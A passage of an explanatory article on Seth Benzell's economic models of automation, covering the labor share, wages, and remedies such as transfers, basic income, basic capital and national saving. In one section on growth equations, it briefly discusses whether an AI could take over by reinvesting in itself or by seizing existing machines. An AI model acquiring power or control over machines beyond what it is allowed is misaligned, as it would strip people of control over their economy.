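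These estimates depend on a questionable choice of units. If capital is in thousands of dollars, k is 0.25 instead of 250, and the simple formula implies that any fall in the labor share lowers wages. Benzell and his co-authors faced the same problem in 2021, so they used the French factory data to set how much output rises with capital's share.

If the American labor share falls from 60 to 59 percent, Autor and Kausik's estimate implies that wages rise by about 4 percent and output by almost 6 percent. The French figure implies that, until new capital arrives, output rises by 0.3 percent and the average wage falls by about 1.4 percent. It is the safer guide because it does not depend on the units. Autor and Kausik's general point still holds, but how often it applies is much less certain than they suggest. They also warn that many workers can lose even when the average wage rises, and that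 wages would fall if the labor share declined because companies gained market power.

### Does the labor share have to approach zero?

Philip Trammell takes up the other end of the forecast in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). He shows that even a mild taste for things only people can provide, such as concerts with human performers, could keep the labor share high. In his example, a person's well-being is

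10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L the amount of human services. Machines can provide up to ten times as much well-being as people can. But if L stays at 1 while K grows from 1 to 5 and then to 10, the labor share rises from 9 to 52 and then to 99 percent. People already have so many machine-made goods that more of them are worth almost nothing.

Trammell nevertheless thinks the labor share will probably approach zero, because machines will also invent new goods that compete with human services for people's time. He compares human services to the original Coca-Cola, which fell from over half of American soda sales in 1940 to under a fifth today as other drinks appeared. This is a reason to doubt that Benzell's silver coins will amount to much, but it doesn't contradict Benzell's forecast, since that forecast covers one century and Trammell sets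 no date. Trammell adds that a labor share stuck at, say, 3 percent would leave wealth and power almost as concentrated as a share of zero. He takes no firm position on wages.

### What has changed since 2015

In 2015, Benzell's main concern was that automation would reduce saving and leave later generations poorer. He still thinks this can happen, but he now considers higher wages more likely than not, and his simulations focus more on which workers and countries gain. His view changed partly because the simulations include foreign savings and background productivity growth, which the small models left out.

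Benzell and colleagues now use their 17-region model mainly to study population. The current version, in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*, includes automation in its baseline, where capital's share of American income rises from 34 to 37 percent by 2050. In scenarios with faster AI, that share rises to 44 or 60 percent.

In the baseline, wages again rise while the labor share falls. The average American wage rises by about half by 2050 and more than doubles by 2100. Low-skilled workers' share of national income falls from 22 to 16 percent by 2050, but output more than doubles while the population grows by 15 percent. If low-skilled workers remain the same fraction of the population, their labor income per person rises by about half.

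In the fastest scenario, the United States produces 25.3 percent of world output in 2100, compared with 14.4 percent in the baseline. Sub-Saharan Africa does not adopt the new technology this century. Its output per person was 5.9 percent of the American level in 2017, and by 2100 it falls to 4.6 percent in the baseline and 1.6 percent in the fastest scenario.

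## Remedies: transfers, shared capital and national saving

A government that wants to prevent the losses in Benzell's models can change who receives income, at what age they receive it, who owns the capital, or how much the country saves. Benzell has studied policies of each kind. Some work well in a small model of a closed economy but badly in a country that investors can leave.

### Transfers from the old to the young

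In *Robots: Curse or Blessing?*, Sachs and colleagues propose taxing retirees' capital income and giving the revenue to the young. The transfer equals the fall in the wage, so young people have the same income as before robots improved. They save as much as before, so the next generation starts with as much capital. Because that capital is now more productive, output is higher. The extra output goes to the old, who remain better off even after paying the tax.

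In the earlier illustration, robots with a productivity of 1.5 cut the wage from 0.344 to 0.314. Suppose each old generation pays 0.02 to the young, starting in the first period with robots. The first old generation to pay saved 0.138 from the earlier wage and receives 0.207 from those savings. After the payment it keeps 0.187, still more than the 0.172 it would have had without robots. The next generation has 0.334 when young, saves 0.134 and keeps 0.181 in old age. It spends slightly less in youth and slightly more in old age than people did before robots, and is 0.1 percent better off overall.

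| Robot productivity | Each old generation pays | Young just before the robots | Later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | nothing | +7.6% | −1.8% |
| 1.5 | 0.02 | +3.3% | +0.1% |
| 1.5 | 0.03 (the full fall in the wage) | +1.0% | +1.0% |
| 10 | nothing | +130% | −19% |
| 10 | 0.223 (the full fall in the wage) | +114% | +114% |

The transfer matters much more when robots are very productive. With a productivity of 10, the first generation gives up only a small part of its gain, and later generations' standard of living more than doubles instead of falling by a fifth.

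The tax rates are high, however. In the first simulation by Sachs and colleagues, the government has to take about 70 percent of retirees' capital income and keep doing so in every later period. A generation that accepted the grant in its youth and abolished the tax in its old age would gain at its children's expense.

The transfer doesn't necessarily raise the labor share. In the "noisy U" simulation, it makes people better off but lowers the labor share even further in some periods, because the extra saving leads to more investment and more capital income.

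In *Robots Are Us*, Benzell and colleagues recommend taxing the high-tech workers who gain from the boom and investing the money. This public investment replaces the lost saving and keeps the capital stock and wages from falling.

### Measures that can backfire

*Robots Are Us* also warns against weakening intellectual property rights or requiring programmers to make their code open source. The authors simulate code that any number of firms can use at once. If coders can charge every firm for it, more durable code raises lifetime welfare by 11.5 percent in the long run. If everyone can use the code for free one period after it is written, low-tech workers gain 8.0 percent but high-tech workers lose 9.7 percent.

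Free code does harm in two ways. Coders cannot sell the future use of their work, so they have less reason to write any. Free code also makes it cheaper to start a firm, so the number of firms rises by 43 percent in the long run. These firms have less capital per unit of code, which makes new code less valuable. But having more firms also makes economic power less concentrated, which the authors see as an advantage of open code. Their case for ownership depends on new firms being able to enter the market. If a few companies could keep others out, more durable code could again leave later generations worse off, even with strong property rights.

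Limits on labor supply, which the paper takes to include a higher minimum wage, might raise wages for a while. But they reduce workers' total income, which reduces saving and therefore the capital that later wages depend on. The model is a poor test of minimum wages, though, because everyone in it works full time and no employer has the power to hold pay down.

Governments can also force firms to automate. In *Simulating Endogenous Global Automation*, Benzell and colleagues simulate a policy that requires Indian firms to adopt the newest technology from 2067, although it is unprofitable for them. India's output rises by up to 1.5 percent, partly because the technology attracts capital and partly because lower wages make people work longer hours. Young low-skilled Indians lose 11 to 20 percent of lifetime welfare, while young high-skilled Indians gain 10 to 20 percent. If the government lifts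 the requirement, firms immediately return to the old technology. The policy does not raise output in any of the other regions that do not automate on their own.

### A basic income

A universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to every adult, changes who receives income but not who owns capital. The 2021 paper constructs a UBI that leaves no generation of Americans worse off than if automation had stopped. The authors' summary on the economics site VoxEU puts the payment at $250 a month in 2025 and $650 in 2050, in 2017 dollars. At its peak, the UBI costs 5.1 percent of output, slightly more than the United States spent on Social Security in 2017.

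Middle- and high-skilled workers pay for it through a higher income tax, but only from 2037. Until then the government borrows, because people near retirement would otherwise pay the tax without having gained much from automation. Public debt settles at 151 percent of output instead of 106 percent. High-skilled workers eventually pay income tax rates of 49 to 53 percent. There are too few of them to cover the whole cost, so middle-skilled workers have to pay 20 to 30 percent.

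The UBI offsets young low-skilled workers' losses from automation, but leaves them barely better off than they would have been with neither. High-skilled people born in 2050 still gain 4.5 percent, compared with 24.2 percent without the UBI.

This plan spares older people, whereas the 2015 transfer makes them pay. In the small models, retirees receive a windfall from much higher returns on their savings. In the 2021 simulation, automation hardly raises interest rates, so retirees have little to give up and the government can borrow cheaply. If automation moved at ten times its past pace, the interest rate in 2050 would be 8.7 percent instead of 3.2 percent. Borrowing would cost the government much more, but it could also tax a larger windfall from older savers.

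In *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI*, Benzell and Ye simulated fast automation with a UBI that pays Americans $5,000 a year on top of existing benefits. The UBI considerably raises the welfare of the lowest-earning 76 percent, makes everyone else worse off and lowers output by 2 to 3 percent by 2050. Low-skilled people do best if a progressive income tax pays for it, because they would pay part of a consumption tax or a general tax increase.

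If the United States alone raises its corporate tax to pay for the UBI, every group loses. Companies that rely heavily on capital can invest elsewhere, which shrinks the tax base. That base is already small. In the 2021 simulation, even a tax rate of nearly 100 percent would barely bring in revenue equal to 5 percent of output. Benzell and Ye think the tax would be more attractive if countries raised it together.

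The 2015 proposal taxes retirees instead of companies, so retirees could not escape the tax just by moving a factory abroad. But the 2021 paper also rejects a tax on capital income, because the rate would have to exceed 40 percent to pay for the UBI and the tax would severely reduce the American capital stock. The small model rules out this loss of capital by assuming that there is no other country to invest in and that people save the same share of their income whatever the tax.

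### Giving people capital

Universal basic capital (UBC) gives savings or a stake in capital to people who have no wealth, so that they receive part of the income that no longer goes to workers. In the 2024 version, every American aged 21 to 35 outside the top 4 percent of earners receives $500 a year until 2030. The government also taxes young workers' spending and returns the money to them as a lump sum, which discourages spending without making young people as a group poorer. Benzell and Ye set the tax high enough to create extra savings worth 10 percent of output by 2030, or about $50,000 per young adult.

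A few years of $500 payments add up to a few thousand dollars, so young people have to save most of the $50,000 by spending less. The policy is therefore closer to a strong push to save than to a gift of capital.

Low-skilled people born between 1980 and 2009 gain from it, but middle-skilled people lose. American output is 0.5 percent lower by 2050 and 5 percent lower by 2100. Benzell and Ye give several reasons:

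- Most of the extra savings flow abroad, and they are small compared with the wealth that people in Asia and the Middle East are accumulating.
- Low-skilled people work less in middle age because they have more capital income.
- The taxes that pay for the subsidy discourage work and saving.

These reasons make the small loss by 2050 plausible, but they do not explain why the loss would be ten times as large by 2100, when the program would have been over for 70 years and even its youngest participants would be over 90. The long-run figure therefore deserves little weight.

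The welfare results also depend on how one judges impatience. In the model, people lose welfare when they save more than they want to. Benzell and Ye say that anyone who thinks young people are irrationally impatient should look instead at how much wealth, leisure and consumption they end up with. Benzell and Ye expect better results without the $500 subsidy, or if all countries adopted similar programs.

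A sovereign wealth fund, which invests on behalf of a country's citizens, is another way to share capital. Benzell and Imas also discussed such funds on Justified Posteriors. If the fund pays out only in retirement, it may add nothing to national saving. Suppose it takes a dollar from a young worker, invests it and returns the proceeds when the worker is old. In the two-period model, the worker saves a dollar less because the fund is already saving it. Total saving rises only if the money comes from someone who would have spent it, or if the worker had no savings to cut. If the economy suffered from too little spending, as in Imas's model, locking money away until retirement would worsen the shortfall.

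### Saving as growth policy

Benzell calls national saving his "hobby horse" in his conversation with Fradkin about Restrepo's paper. In the AK model of full automation, once wear and tear is included, the economy grows at the rate

sA − d

where s is the share of output that people save, A is the output from each unit of capital and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. With A at 0.5 and d at 5 percent, saving 20 percent of output gives growth of 5 percent a year, and saving 30 percent gives 10 percent. People who switch to the higher rate spend less at first, but by the third year they are spending more than they otherwise would have. After 30 years their economy is four times as large as it would have been.

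In an economy that still needs workers, each addition to capital raises output by less than the last, so higher saving speeds up growth only for a time. Under full automation, higher saving raises growth permanently. Growth depends on A as well as on saving. Raising A from 0.5 to 0.75 would also lift growth from 5 to 10 percent, with saving still at 20 percent.

This equation is also part of why Benzell worries less about a sudden AI takeover. He thinks power is connected to output, and output in these models grows at a steady rate, even if that rate is high. Fradkin replied that nobody knows how much an advanced AI would reinvest in its own growth, and that the argument doesn't rule out an AI building an automated factory and tripling itself within a week.

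With A at 0.5, reinvestment alone could not triple an AI's capital in a week. Even an AI that saved everything would grow by only 45 percent a year. To triple in a week, capital would have to produce twice its own value every week. But nothing in Benzell's models prevents A from becoming that large, so they are reassuring only if physically building machines remains slow. An AI might also gain power by taking over existing machines, which would not show up as growth.

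### Whose saving, and who benefits

In the UBC result, Americans save more but American output falls, which seems to contradict Benzell's call for more saving. Two differences explain most of the apparent conflict. First, production in the 2024 simulation still needs workers, so extra capital has diminishing returns. Second, the growth equation describes the whole world or a closed economy. When one country saves more, much of the money pays for machines elsewhere. Its citizens receive the income from those machines, but the output counts as foreign. National saving can therefore make Americans richer without making American output grow faster.

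Once machines do all the work, people without capital have no income to save, so a higher national saving rate does little for them. A household with even a small stake can grow its wealth as fast as the economy if it saves the same share of its income as everyone else. The best argument for UBC, even if it adds nothing to output, is that it gives people without capital that first stake.

A UBI could also pass on the benefits of growth, but its effect on growth depends on how it is funded. Suppose the economy saves 30 percent of output and grows by 10 percent a year, and the government gives 10 percent of output to people who own nothing and spend it all. If the owners of capital pay by investing less, saving falls to 20 percent and growth to 5 percent. If they pay by spending less on themselves, growth stays at 10 percent.

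In the podcast episode *Basil Halperin*, Benzell and Fradkin talked with Halperin, of the University of Virginia, about which taxes would suit such an economy. Halperin cited work by his colleagues Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who find that taxing consumption is better than taxing capital even when capital does all the work, as long as the tax raises enough money. He reasoned that a capital tax amounts to a tax on future spending that rises the longer people save. If savings earn 10 percent a year and the government takes half of the return, someone who waits one year has 4.5 percent less to spend than without the tax, and someone who waits 30 years has 75 percent less.

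Benzell agreed that many people find it hard to accept that a consumption tax is better for the poor than a capital tax, because they see that the rich own most of the capital. He said his adviser once spent half an hour trying to convince Bernie Sanders of it. A consumption tax could also do part of what the 2015 transfer was meant to do. Retirees pay the tax when they spend their savings, so giving the revenue to the young would move money from old to young without lowering the return on new saving.

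Halperin would go further and start by taxing pollution, unimproved land and natural resources. Benzell noted that if land were the only scarce thing left, it would be very expensive, so a tax on it could raise a lot of money, but added that a pure AK economy has no scarce resource to tax. The revenue from a land tax therefore depends on how scarce land and resources become, and Halperin did not know how quickly that would happen.

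### His advice since generative AI

Benzell now talks more about saving and about who owns capital, and less about compensating the young for lower wages. He had already noted in his 2015 paper with Sachs that policies to raise saving could turn a shrinking economy into one that grows without limit. With that paper's other assumptions unchanged, raising the saving rate from 30 to 50 percent lowers the return on robots needed for lasting growth from about 7.6 to 5.0 per period.

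He has also become more specific about how to pay for redistribution, because the large simulations show how easily capital can leave a country. In 2026 he raised a similar doubt about taxing digital services, because customers can hide where they are. He still thinks that better technology can benefit everyone, but that markets alone may not share the gains.

Benzell also wants governments to commit early to sharing the gains from faster growth. In 2026 he suggested estimating what an extra one or two percentage points of annual growth would be worth and promising part of that amount to a UBI or similar dividend. Payments would then rise automatically if AI made the country richer. He added that the United States already needs about half a percentage point of extra growth just to deal with its existing deficits.

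Benzell was less worried than usual that insurance for workers who lose their jobs to AI would discourage them from looking for work. When many applicants have outdated skills, employers have more trouble finding the right people, so it may do little harm if some of those applicants stop searching for a while.
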